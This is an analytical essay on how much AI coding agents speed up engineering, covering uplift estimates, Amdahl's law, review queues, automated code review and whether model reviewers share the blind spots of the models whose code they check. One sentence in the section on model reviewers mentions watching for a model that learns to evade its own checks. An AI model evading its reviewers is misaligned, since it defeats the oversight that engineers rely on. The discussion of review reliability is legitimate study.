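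The work that filled a day before AI now takes 4.8 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 1.67. The work that fills a day with AI would have taken 24 hours without it, an uplift of 3. The value of a day's work has risen from 1.79 to 4, an uplift of 2.24. All three are correct measures of how much AI has helped, and METR shows that the uplift in value falls between the other two whenever people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task.

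Someone who estimates how long last week's work would have taken by hand is calculating the highest of the three. METR suspects that many people in Anthropic's surveys do this. Asking only about projects they would have worked on without AI helps only partly, because a researcher may still run extra checks and build extra charts within those projects. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick.

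At Anthropic, Claude has done work that nobody would otherwise have spent the hours on. In April 2026 it shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors in the company's API (the interface through which other software uses Anthropic's models) a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. At about 2,000 working hours a year, that is 8,000 hours, or roughly ten per fix.

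This doesn't mean Anthropic gained four years of engineering. Without Claude, the company would not have kept an engineer on these errors until 2030. Someone might have spent a month on the worst of them and left the rest, and Anthropic lists the job among work that "simply wouldn't have happened otherwise". If it would have spent at most three months of engineering time to get the same result, the fixes were worth three months to it. Customers who no longer see those errors still benefit, but adding 8,000 hours to a total of time saved would count more engineering time than Anthropic had ever been willing to spend on the job.

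METR (2026) cites an Anthropic survey in which staff said they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work. METR's own study covered 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript, and METR compared these estimates with the time its staff had actively spent. The estimated time was about 1.5 to 13 times the time spent, depending on the staff member. METR treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on uplift, partly because the model tended to give longer estimates than the staff did for the same work.

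The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. A trial that times tasks one by one would miss the gain from running agents in parallel. The value of that gain depends on the tasks, since the second and third agents may be working on less important ones.

Transcripts also leave out the parts of the day when nobody uses an agent. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes with Claude for four hours, four times as fast as by hand, and then has four hours of meetings. Without Claude, the same work would take 16 hours of coding and four of meetings, so the overall speedup is a factor of 2.5. That factor applies to the new day's work, which includes more coding than the old day's. If the researcher did only the old day's work, with its four hours of hand coding, they would finish in five hours instead of eight, a factor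 of 1.6.

### What an eightfold rise in code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate uplift from Anthropic's line counts rather than from people's impressions. Kwa (2026) argues that if engineers merge 8 times as much code, of the same quality as before, uplift is above 2 even if AI helps only with code. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion, and some colleagues at METR disagree.

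The simplest version treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as planning, writing and interpreting results:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent on code before AI. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function, in which extra code brings diminishing returns unless the other work grows too. If code rises by a factor M and the other work stays the same, uplift is M^β. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of the values people said were reasonable. With M at 8, uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

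This formula assumes a particular value for how easily code can replace other work, which nobody really knows. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with different values of the elasticity of substitution, which is low when the two kinds of work are useful only together and high when one can replace the other.

| Elasticity | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent on code | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
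| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift is nearly the same whether or not code can replace other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If code can't replace other work, researchers spend less time on it as coding gets faster. Producing 8 times as much code then requires an enormous speed-up per hour, but leaves them plenty of time for everything else. If code can replace other work, they spend nearly the whole day on it, and a much smaller speed-up would explain the same rise.

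The cancellation depends on M happening to be close to 8. To a first approximation, the effect of elasticity on uplift is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is zero when M equals e², about 7.39, which is why Kwa's argument is called "8 ≈ e²". It is only 0.08 at M = 8 but would be about 1.5 at M = 20, so the same reasoning would give a much less certain answer if code output kept rising.

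The other assumptions are easier to doubt. Uplift falls below 2 if researchers spent less than a third of their time on code before AI, since the cube root of 8 is 2. The formula also assumes that researchers divide their time to get the most research done, but some may write more code because agents have made it fun. AI also probably helps less with the most important code, and allowing for that lowers Kwa's range to 2.33–2.66.

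Wordy code could inflate the estimate more. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise in code by Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold rise, which lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Nate Rush, also at METR, suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code, for an uplift of only 1.6 under the simple formula. Kwa thinks such large corrections are unlikely, and his central estimate for the effect of coding agents alone is about 2.5.

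The same formula can help check the higher self-reports. With β at one half, uplift is the square root of the product of two increases, one in code and one in other work. The poll's figure of 4 therefore needs a product of 16. An eightfold increase in code would be enough if AI also doubled the pace of everything else, which is possible but a generous assumption. An uplift of 12 needs a product of 144, such as a twelvefold increase in both. In June, Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, which is part of the non-coding half of the job. The internal models behind the twelvefold reports are newer, but they would have to be far better at this part of research for 12 to describe a researcher's whole job.

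## Why does faster coding speed up delivery by less?

Coding is only one step between a task and running software, so an agent that speeds up only the coding leaves the rest of the delivery time unchanged. For example, if a change takes ten days, three of them for coding, an agent that makes the coding 8 times faster cuts those three days to three-eighths of a day. The other seven days remain, so the change takes 7.375 days, and delivery is about 1.36 times faster.

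### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, which speed up only the parts of a program that the processors can share. Let T be the original delivery time, f the fraction of it that goes on the stage that gets faster, and s the factor by which that stage speeds up. The new time is (1 − f)T + fT/s. Dividing the old time by the new one gives Amdahl's law:

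speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). If coding takes 30% of the time, that limit is 1.43, because seven of the ten days would remain even if the code appeared instantly.

Most of the gain also comes early. Coding twice as fast speeds up delivery by a factor of 1.18, 8 times as fast by 1.36, and 16 times as fast by 1.39. After the eightfold speed-up, coding takes only about 5% of the shortened delivery time, so a new model that doubles coding speed again makes delivery less than 3% faster. If nothing else about its process improved, a lab could keep getting much better coding models and barely ship any faster.

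### How engineers divide their time

The result depends heavily on f, and published values run from about 11% to more than 60%, mainly because researchers define coding differently.

For *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities in the previous week. Coding new features took about 11% of their time, slightly less than meetings and other communication (12%). Debugging took 9%, design 6% and code review 5%. The coding figure is low partly because refactoring and writing tests were counted separately. Only 8% of invited developers completed the survey, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security push that may have made the week unusual.

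Atlassian (2025), which sells software to development teams, puts coding at 16% of developers' time. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites the same percentage from a 2024 survey by the research firm IDC, but also cites work that puts coding above 60% when debugging and refactoring are included. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reports estimates from 21 developers at the software company SAP of how they spend a regular week. They put writing code at 29%, meetings at 17%, debugging at 14% and running tests at 10%. Their figure for writing code is close to the 30% in the example above, though the sample is tiny.

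The table applies Amdahl's law to these shares, with everything that counts as coding made 8 times faster.

| Who | What counts as coding | Share of time | Delivery speed-up | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft developers | New features only | 11% | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Atlassian's survey | Coding | 16% | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| SAP developers | Writing code | 29% | 1.34 | 1.41 |
| SAP developers | Writing code, debugging, running tests | 53.3% | 1.87 | 2.14 |
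| Broad definition | Coding with debugging and refactoring | 60% | 2.11 | 2.50 |

The last two rows hold only if the agent speeds up debugging as much as writing code, which is a stronger assumption. In one case, Claude took about two hours to find the debugging flag that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs and confirm a fix, which would normally take two to three days. But Anthropic chose to publish this case, and a single selected example is weak evidence about the average bug.

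None of these surveys covers researchers at AI labs. If those researchers spent half their time coding before AI, as in Kwa's calculation, coding 8 times faster would let them finish the same set of tasks 1.78 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, they would finish only twice as fast.

The share of time spent coding has to be measured before the speed-up. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82% of participants reported spending less time writing code than they used to. A survey of how they spend their time now would therefore give a smaller share than before and understate what AI has already contributed. The SAP developers were also using AI tools, so their 29% may be somewhat low.

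The share of time developers spend coding can also be used to check claims about hours saved. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that 68% of developers in Atlassian's previous annual survey said AI saved them ten or more hours a week. A developer who spends 16% of a 40-hour week coding spends only 6.4 hours on it. Unless these developers coded far more than average, they were either saving much of the time on other work or overestimating. A year later, the share reporting such savings had fallen to 26%, and only 28% of developers reported noticeably less friction in their work than before AI.

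### Queues and unfinished work

The shares above describe hours of work, but a change also spends time waiting. For example, a change might need ten hours of work, three of them coding, and take five eight-hour days from start to release. Coding would be 30% of the work but only 7.5% of the elapsed time. Instant coding would deliver this change only 1.08 times as fast, though it would free three of the engineer's ten hours for other changes.

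Faster coding can also lengthen the wait, because more changes arrive at the next stage. Two results from queueing theory show by how much. Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, applies to any stable system:

average number in the system = arrival rate × average time each spends there

If a reviewer receives nine changes a day and each stays in review for one day, the reviewer has nine changes in review on average.

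Now suppose the reviewer can handle ten changes a day, with random arrivals and random review times. Let a be the number of arrivals per day and W the average time in days that a change spends waiting and under review. By Little's law, a new change finds aW others ahead of it on average. Each takes a tenth of a day, and so does the new change's own review, so W = (aW + 1)/10. (The standard model uses a distribution of review times in which a half-finished review takes as long to complete, on average, as a fresh one, so the change already under review counts in full.) Rearranging gives:

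W = 1/(10 − a)

| Arrivals per day | Average time in review (days) | Unfinished changes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 | 19 |

When arrivals rise from six changes a day to nine, the reviewer finishes 50% more of them, but each takes four times as long to get through review. Another half a change per day doubles that time. The delay grows this way because arrivals are uneven. A busy morning creates a backlog, and the reviewer can't save idle time from a quiet afternoon for the next busy morning. If changes came at exact intervals and every review took the same time, no change would have to wait unless more than ten arrived per day. Agents may make arrivals less even, since one engineer can start five of them before lunch and submit all the results in the afternoon.

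Above ten changes a day the formula no longer applies, because the queue never settles. If 12 changes arrive each day and the reviewer finishes ten, the backlog grows by two. After 20 working days, 40 changes are waiting and a new one has four days of reviews ahead of it. A team that doubled its coding output from six changes a day to 12 would finish only ten. In practice, people would submit less, review less carefully or find another reviewer long before the queue reached hundreds. Anthropic, which applies Amdahl's law to its own organisation, says human review became a bottleneck as the company produced more code. It also has more new ideas, tools and simulations than it can pursue.

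A little extra capacity at the bottleneck shortens delays considerably, though. If 9.5 changes arrive a day, raising a reviewer's capacity from 10 to 11 changes a day cuts the average time from two days to two-thirds of a day. Real teams have several reviewers and can put urgent changes first, so the exact figures will differ, but delays generally rise steeply as a stage nears its capacity.

Unfinished work can also pile up before review. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) gives the example of a team that finishes ten changes a week and has 20 in progress, so each takes two weeks on average. If agents let the team keep 40 in progress but it still finishes ten a week, each change takes four weeks on average, and customers wait twice as long even though everyone looks busier.

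### When the rest of the work changes

Amdahl's law assumes that the stages and the amount of work stay the same, but agents can change both. They can speed up part of the 70% that isn't coding by helping with review, testing and debugging. The next table uses the same ten-day change, with three days of coding.

| Coding | Everything else | Delivery speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times faster | Unchanged | 1.36 |
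| 1.5 times faster | 1.5 times faster | 1.50 |
| 8 times faster | 1.25 times faster | 1.67 |
| 8 times faster | 2 times faster | 2.58 |
| 8 times faster | Takes 20% longer | 1.14 |

Making every stage 1.5 times faster speeds up delivery more than making coding instant. A lab with very fast coding agents would therefore gain more from modest help with everything else than from still faster coding. Developers in the SAP study, who rated their AI use on a four-point scale, reported using it almost as much for running and writing tests (3.14) and debugging (3.0) as for writing code (3.18).

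The last row is also realistic, because AI can create work in other stages. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of how people use coding agents, analysed 67 answers about what had made them lose time. About half described wrong or poor output, including output that looked right at first, and 18% mentioned the effort of checking it. If the other stages took 37.5% longer, the extra time would cancel the whole gain from coding 8 times faster.

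Teams can also remove a stage. For example, an engineer who used to spend a day writing a design document and waiting for comments might now show colleagues a working prototype instead. Cutting that day from the other seven days raises the speed-up from 1.36 to 1.57. But the prototype may not reveal mistakes that colleagues would have caught in the document.

Running several agents at once lets an engineer work on one change while another waits for tests, but it doesn't reduce the time the engineer spends on each change. If each change needs ten hours of the engineer's time and agents take over the three hours of coding, it still needs seven. The engineer can then handle 1.43 times as many changes, regardless of the number of agents. To do better, the engineer has to spend less time on each change, for example by letting an agent investigate failures and reading only its conclusion. Supervising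 agents doesn't seem to exhaust most people. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 51% of technical users said agents had lowered their cognitive load and 31% said agents had raised it.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the amount of work is fixed. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson countered Amdahl's pessimism by arguing that people with more computing power tend to tackle bigger problems. Similarly, an engineer might keep spending 30% of the week on code but write 8 times as much of it. Each week would then contain 0.7 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.1 weeks of work by the old standard. The figure of 1.36 measures how much faster the engineer would finish the old work. As with METR's measures of uplift, the gain in value probably lies between the two figures.

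Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged lines must come from engineers writing more code per change, moving faster through the stages other than coding, or both. If each change still needed the same amount of code and the same time in other stages, an eightfold rise would be possible only if coding had taken at least 87.5% of engineers' time before AI, far above any of the survey figures.

Interviews also suggest that people change what they work on. Respondents in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* describe using agents for unfamiliar code, exploration and tasks they would otherwise have put off. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) draws on interviews with 20 people who build software engineering agents, 18 of whom also use such agents in their daily work. It concludes that faster implementation speeds up iteration without shortening development. One interviewee said, "Writing code isn't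 the slow bit, it never was." A team that tries five versions of a feature in the time it once took to build one may release a better feature on the same date, but that improvement would not show up in measures of delivery speed.

### Individual output and delivery in practice

DORA, a Google Cloud research programme, has surveyed software professionals about delivery for more than a decade. In 2024 it estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower delivery throughput and 7.2% higher instability, a measure of failed and unplanned releases. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 responses, found instead that people who had adopted AI more fully reported higher throughput and individual effectiveness. They still reported more instability, and about as much friction as everyone else.

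These results are correlations between survey answers. DORA's measure of adoption includes how much people trust AI output, so enthusiasts may rate both the tools and their own team's results generously. The 2025 survey is also old for this subject, since 61% of respondents had never used AI in agent mode. DORA measures lead time from commit to production, so a team that cut its coding time from three days to one would show no improvement on that measure.

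How much a team gains from AI seems to depend on how its software and organisation are structured. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) reports that teams with loosely coupled systems and fast feedback benefit from AI, while those with tightly coupled systems and slow processes see little or no benefit. This fits the queueing argument, because if a team needs approval from three others to release its part of the software, every change has to wait in three more queues.

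DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) predicts that most organisations will become less productive for a while after they adopt AI, as people learn the tools, check more code and adapt their testing and approval processes. It describes developers writing code faster, then the code piling up as it waits for manual security reviews. The later recovery, which DORA's chart labels "eventual exponential growth", is part of a conceptual model. DORA says the depth and length of the dip in productivity are unpredictable, so slow delivery today doesn't show a company that rapid growth is coming.

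There is less academic evidence on delivery than on individual output. Demirer and colleagues are among the few who follow software to its users, and they found no rise in total app usage. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tracked work only as far as merged pull requests, so the 24% gain they found at Microsoft may or may not have reached customers.

Vendors have more data, but also a commercial interest in finding problems that their products address. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports, from the company's own data, that developers with AI assistants completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, while organisations' delivery measures stayed flat. If both counts cover the same work, pull requests per task rose by 64%, so most of the near-doubling in pull requests would come from developers dividing tasks into more pieces.

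CircleCI, the CI vendor behind Confident Commit, analysed more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026. Since the first quarter, activity had risen by 40% on branches for unfinished work but by only 17% on main branches. Some of that gap may be harmless, because agents make it easy to try an idea and throw it away. Still, the median main-branch workflow ran about 1.7 times a day, about the same as in the second quarter. The top 5% ran 10.4 times as often as the median, up from 9.1 times a quarter earlier, so a minority of teams is getting much more work onto the main branch.

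Spotify may have sped up delivery by more than faster coding alone would allow. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI-assisted development. That is well above the 1.43-fold limit for a company where coding takes 30% of the time and nothing else changes. Smaller individual code changes could account for some of the rise, but Spotify also changed much else, including its testing, monitoring and ability to roll back faulty releases.

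## Can code review keep up?

Review used to keep pace with coding because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, Osmani (2026) recalls in *Agentic Code Review*, so nobody had to plan for review capacity. This is no longer true now that agents write code. If engineers merge 8 times as many lines as before, as at Anthropic, and a colleague still reads every line at the old speed, reviewing takes 8 times as long. Developers at Microsoft spent about 5% of their week on review in mid-2024. Eight times that would be 40%, not counting the time engineers need to read what their own agents wrote.

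### What reviewers do besides finding bugs

Finding bugs is only one purpose of code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) also lists improving the code, spreading knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes and sharing ownership of the codebase. In the export-button example, the reviewer learns that the server's date format has changed, which will help if invoices break next month. The reviewer can ask whether the fix solves the problem users complained about, and can point to an existing function that converts dates, so the codebase doesn't end up with two. Approval also makes a second person answerable for the change.

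Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at Microsoft and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those who could compare, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some of this shift is welcome, because AI tools now catch many small errors first. But 56% spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem. Code authors also discuss design with reviewers less in advance, because an agent can build a prototype before anyone has agreed on the plan.

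### The bottleneck at Anthropic and elsewhere

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reported that code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Only 16% of the company's pull requests had been getting substantive review comments. In June, Anthropic warned that if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, review will limit AI development.

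Neither account gives review times or queue lengths, but Meta has published more detail. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over a year the average human-submitted change grew by 106% in lines and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, which together make roughly three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

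*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that agents cause such delays. It uses records from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times to compare firms that had just adopted them with firms that hadn't yet. Coding agents raised coding productivity, but reviews also took longer, more changes needed revision and reviewers left more comments, so the gain in coding didn't fully turn into more software. A November update covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026).

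The extra comments and revisions mean each change takes more work. The reviewer may therefore handle fewer than the ten changes a day assumed in the queueing example, just as more changes arrive.

### How agent-written pull requests fare

Most research on agent-written pull requests draws on AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 GitHub repositories (*VeeReview*, 2026). Researchers usually narrow it to popular projects, where human review is more likely. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) looked at projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and found 11,048 pull requests that had been merged or rejected. The projects merged 61% of them, and about 11% had no human comment. Bug fixes seem to do worse. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects rejected 46% of 3,225 fixes from four agents.

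*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that in the same popular repositories, maintainers accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, and automated reviewers comment on agents' pull requests more often. One study it cites compared pull requests made with Claude Code to others from the same people in the same projects, and found that the Claude Code ones had a lower merge rate. Because the developers were the same, differences in their skill can't explain the gap, but they may have given Claude different kinds of work.

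Rejection doesn't necessarily mean bad code, since many rejected pull requests were duplicates or were abandoned by reviewers. Most were closed without a comment on any specific line. Larger changes were less likely to be merged. Merging is also a weak sign of quality, because developers in Hua's sample of public projects nearly always merged their own work.

Even the number of review comments is hard to interpret, because ten comments telling an agent to try again may involve less scrutiny than two careful questions about the design. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) separates comments that steer an agent from other human review.

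AIDev's acceptance rates are a poor guide to code review at labs. Its pull requests come from 2025 agents, and the volunteers who maintain open-source projects have no obligation to accept work from strangers, whereas an engineer at a lab usually submits work that colleagues have asked for. The rise in review effort that Chen and Stratton found inside firms is a better guide.

### Smaller and better-prepared changes

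Reviewers at Microsoft complain most often that changes are too large. Almost half (47%) said this happened at least half the time, and 60% said it happened more often than before AI, while 13% said less often. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that the median pull request grew by 64% in data from DX, a company that measures developer productivity.

Some teams block changes above a certain size, and Anthropic's figures for its automated reviewer give some support for this. The reviewer finds an average of 7.5 issues in changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in changes of fewer than 50. That is fewer than 7.5 issues per thousand lines in the large changes and more than ten in the small ones. Large changes may contain more routine code, but the reviewer may also miss more issues in them.

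Splitting a change doesn't reduce the amount of code to read, and it can hide how the pieces fit together. One interviewee's team at Microsoft had several interdependent pull requests open at once, which made it impossible to know what merging one would do. Smaller changes also make throughput statistics look better. Jellyfish, which sells engineering analytics, reports that its developers more than doubled their throughput with an AI reviewer and that their pull requests were 82% smaller than non-users'. Splitting the same work into pull requests 82% smaller would by itself produce more than five times as many of them.

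The developers Newman and colleagues surveyed favored preparation by the author over size limits. Asked for the two most helpful measures they had used or seen, apart from AI review tools, 27% chose having authors review their own changes before submitting them, and 26% chose telling reviewers what the author intended. Only 11% chose size limits. These are opinions, not measured effects, but the top two answers both address the problem of authors submitting code they haven't read, which size limits don't.

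### Automated first review

An automated reviewer can start immediately. Atlassian found that its engineers waited an average of 18 hours for a first comment, about a quarter of the time from opening a pull request to finishing it. The company says its own tool cut that wait to zero, but a person may still take just as long to approve the change.

Anthropic's code review system sends several agents to look for bugs in parallel. They check one another's findings to filter out false alarms, then rank the remaining bugs by severity. A human still decides whether to approve the change. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25 on average. In one case the system flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's login system, and the engineer said they would not have noticed. After Anthropic introduced the system, the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from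 16% to 54%. The system's own comments probably account for most of that rise, so it isn't evidence that people now read more carefully.

Anthropic has also tested automated review on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. It estimated that reviewing every change would have caught about a third of them before they reached production. Those bugs had passed the checks in place at the time, so the result suggests that automated review would improve on existing practice.

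But the test can't measure how many false alarms would come with that gain. Suppose 10,000 changes include 30 that later cause incidents, and the reviewer flags ten of the 30. It scores one-third whether it also flags 20 harmless changes or 2,000. With 20, one warning in three is useful, but with 2,000 only one in 201 is, and engineers would soon stop reading them. Anthropic says that engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect, which is encouraging, though an engineer who ignores a comment may not mark it at all.

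The test also doesn't show how well Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, because Anthropic describes the bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed in their own code. The sample includes only bugs that caused incidents in a chat product. A bug that makes a data pipeline silently drop long documents might never cause an incident, so this kind of test would exclude it.

OpenAI deliberately lets its reviewer miss some bugs to keep false alarms down. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want each comment to be worth more than the attention it takes:

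value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct review comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with an 80% chance of being correct then saves 48 − 10 − 4 = 34 minutes on average. One with a 20% chance loses 14 minutes, and the break-even point is 37.5%. A reviewer that reports every suspicion can therefore find more bugs and still slow the team down. Prompting can make this worse, as *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that detailed instructions may lead models to report errors in correct code.

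At Microsoft, 78% of those who had used AI for code review said it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews than people who hadn't used it, probably because those with the longest queues have the most reason to use AI. More than half also said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time.

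### Do model reviewers share the author's blind spots?

At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes code and reviews it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders surveyed, 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote. A model that writes a bug because it has learned incorrectly how a library works may approve the bug for the same reason.

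Adding a reviewer helps less when reviewers tend to miss the same bugs. Two reviewers who each catch 40% of bugs will together catch 64% if they work independently and their misses are unrelated, but only 40% if they always catch the same bugs.

Models from different companies can also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

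Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, still missing more than four in ten. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using different models. A weaker model from another company was no better at reviewing than the model that wrote the work.

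*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems. Each model wrote solutions, then reviewed its own and the other model's. The reviewer could correct a program or return it unchanged, but could not run it. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
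|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 fixed many of its own mistakes, so a model can catch at least some of its own errors. But when it reviewed Claude's programs, it broke 13 correct ones and repaired three. The reviewer's skill seems to have mattered more than whether it was a different model from the one that wrote the code. Claude also did slightly better writing alone than reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts, at about half the cost per problem.

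Models' favouritism towards their own code looks like a smaller worry. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solutions over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's, 63% and 64% of the time. The remaining gap disappeared once the code had a uniform style, which suggests that Claude chose its own code mainly because it was well documented.

In OpenAI's deployment data, authors changed their code after 46% of the AI reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on human ones. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found a larger share in human code, and its performance fell faster on Codex's code when it had less computation. Blind spots shared by the reviewer and Codex could explain both results. But authors may have been careless about acting on comments, and the bug sample may have been skewed because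 it included only bugs that people had already confirmed. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code, but they are watching for a model that learns to evade its own checks.

The usual reply is that a second agent can differ from the first in more than its parameters. It can work from a different prompt, look only for security flaws, or start without the author's conversation. The evidence that a fresh start alone helps is weak, since Song found no significant improvement from it. Tools look more promising. OpenAI's reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run code. If a reviewer writes a test that sends an old-format date to the invoices page and the page crashes, the crash reveals the bug regardless of either model's assumptions about dates.

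### Tests and proofs in place of reading

Some engineers would have people read much less code. Laycock (2026) suggests in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* that teams have been using review to solve the wrong problems. A strong set of tests can check thousands of cases in minutes. A formal proof can establish that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, and a computer can check the proof however long the code is.

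Formal proof shifts the difficulty to writing the right specification. A proof that the export button always sends dates in a certain format doesn't help if someone specified the wrong format. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a blog post about a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports the argument that checking whether an agent's output matches what its user wanted is now harder than producing it. Checking research code is especially difficult because the researcher often doesn't know the right answer in advance.

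Passing tests can also give false confidence. One Microsoft developer described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken mail viewing for nearly everyone. The team noticed only after merging it.

Meta uses a narrower version of the idea for mechanical edits, such as replacing an old function name in thousands of files. Engineers review the editing program once, and its changes can then skip individual review. This works because the program follows fixed rules. When a language model makes the edits, the results can vary, so Meta checks each one.

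### Routing by risk and merging without a person

Meta's system for those checks is called RADAR. It sorts changes by risk so people can focus on the dangerous ones. When an agent submits a change, RADAR first applies fixed rules that exclude certain code, such as code subject to financial-reporting law. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. Finally, a language model reviews the code and must rate its confidence that everything in it is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. A change that passes all three stages merges after a delay, during which a person can still stop it.

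To qualify for this treatment, each type of automated task must also have had no incidents and few reversals over the previous 60 days, and most types have a daily limit. By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the incident rate was one-fiftieth as high.

Meta chose the safest changes for RADAR, so those rates are weaker evidence for automation than they seem. In Meta's example, a risk score that flags 10% of changes might catch 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then account for 40% of incidents, so each would be less than a thirteenth as likely as a flagged change to cause one, whoever reviewed it. To isolate the effect of removing human reviewers, Meta would have to send a random share of eligible changes to people and compare the results.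 Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random.

At an AI lab, a risk model that learns from recorded incidents would also miss silent training faults. It could rate changes to evaluation or data code as safe mainly because nobody had noticed the damage from earlier changes.

A few companies have dropped human review. Newman and colleagues report that StrongDM, a security software company, instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". In this "software factory" approach, people set goals and build automated checks, and agents do the rest. Cate (2026) points out in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* that most teams aren't starting from scratch, and compares them to roads that human drivers share with self-driving cars. At the other extreme, guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the Debian operating system project require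 human review of every change, partly so that a person remains responsible.

### Approval without understanding

Requiring a person's approval doesn't guarantee that the person has read the code. Microsoft developers described colleagues who approve changes as a formality. Of those surveyed, 47% said they more often review code less thoroughly than they would like, while 19% said they do so less often. Pressure from code authors contributes to this. One interviewee said, "They want an approval, they don't want a review."

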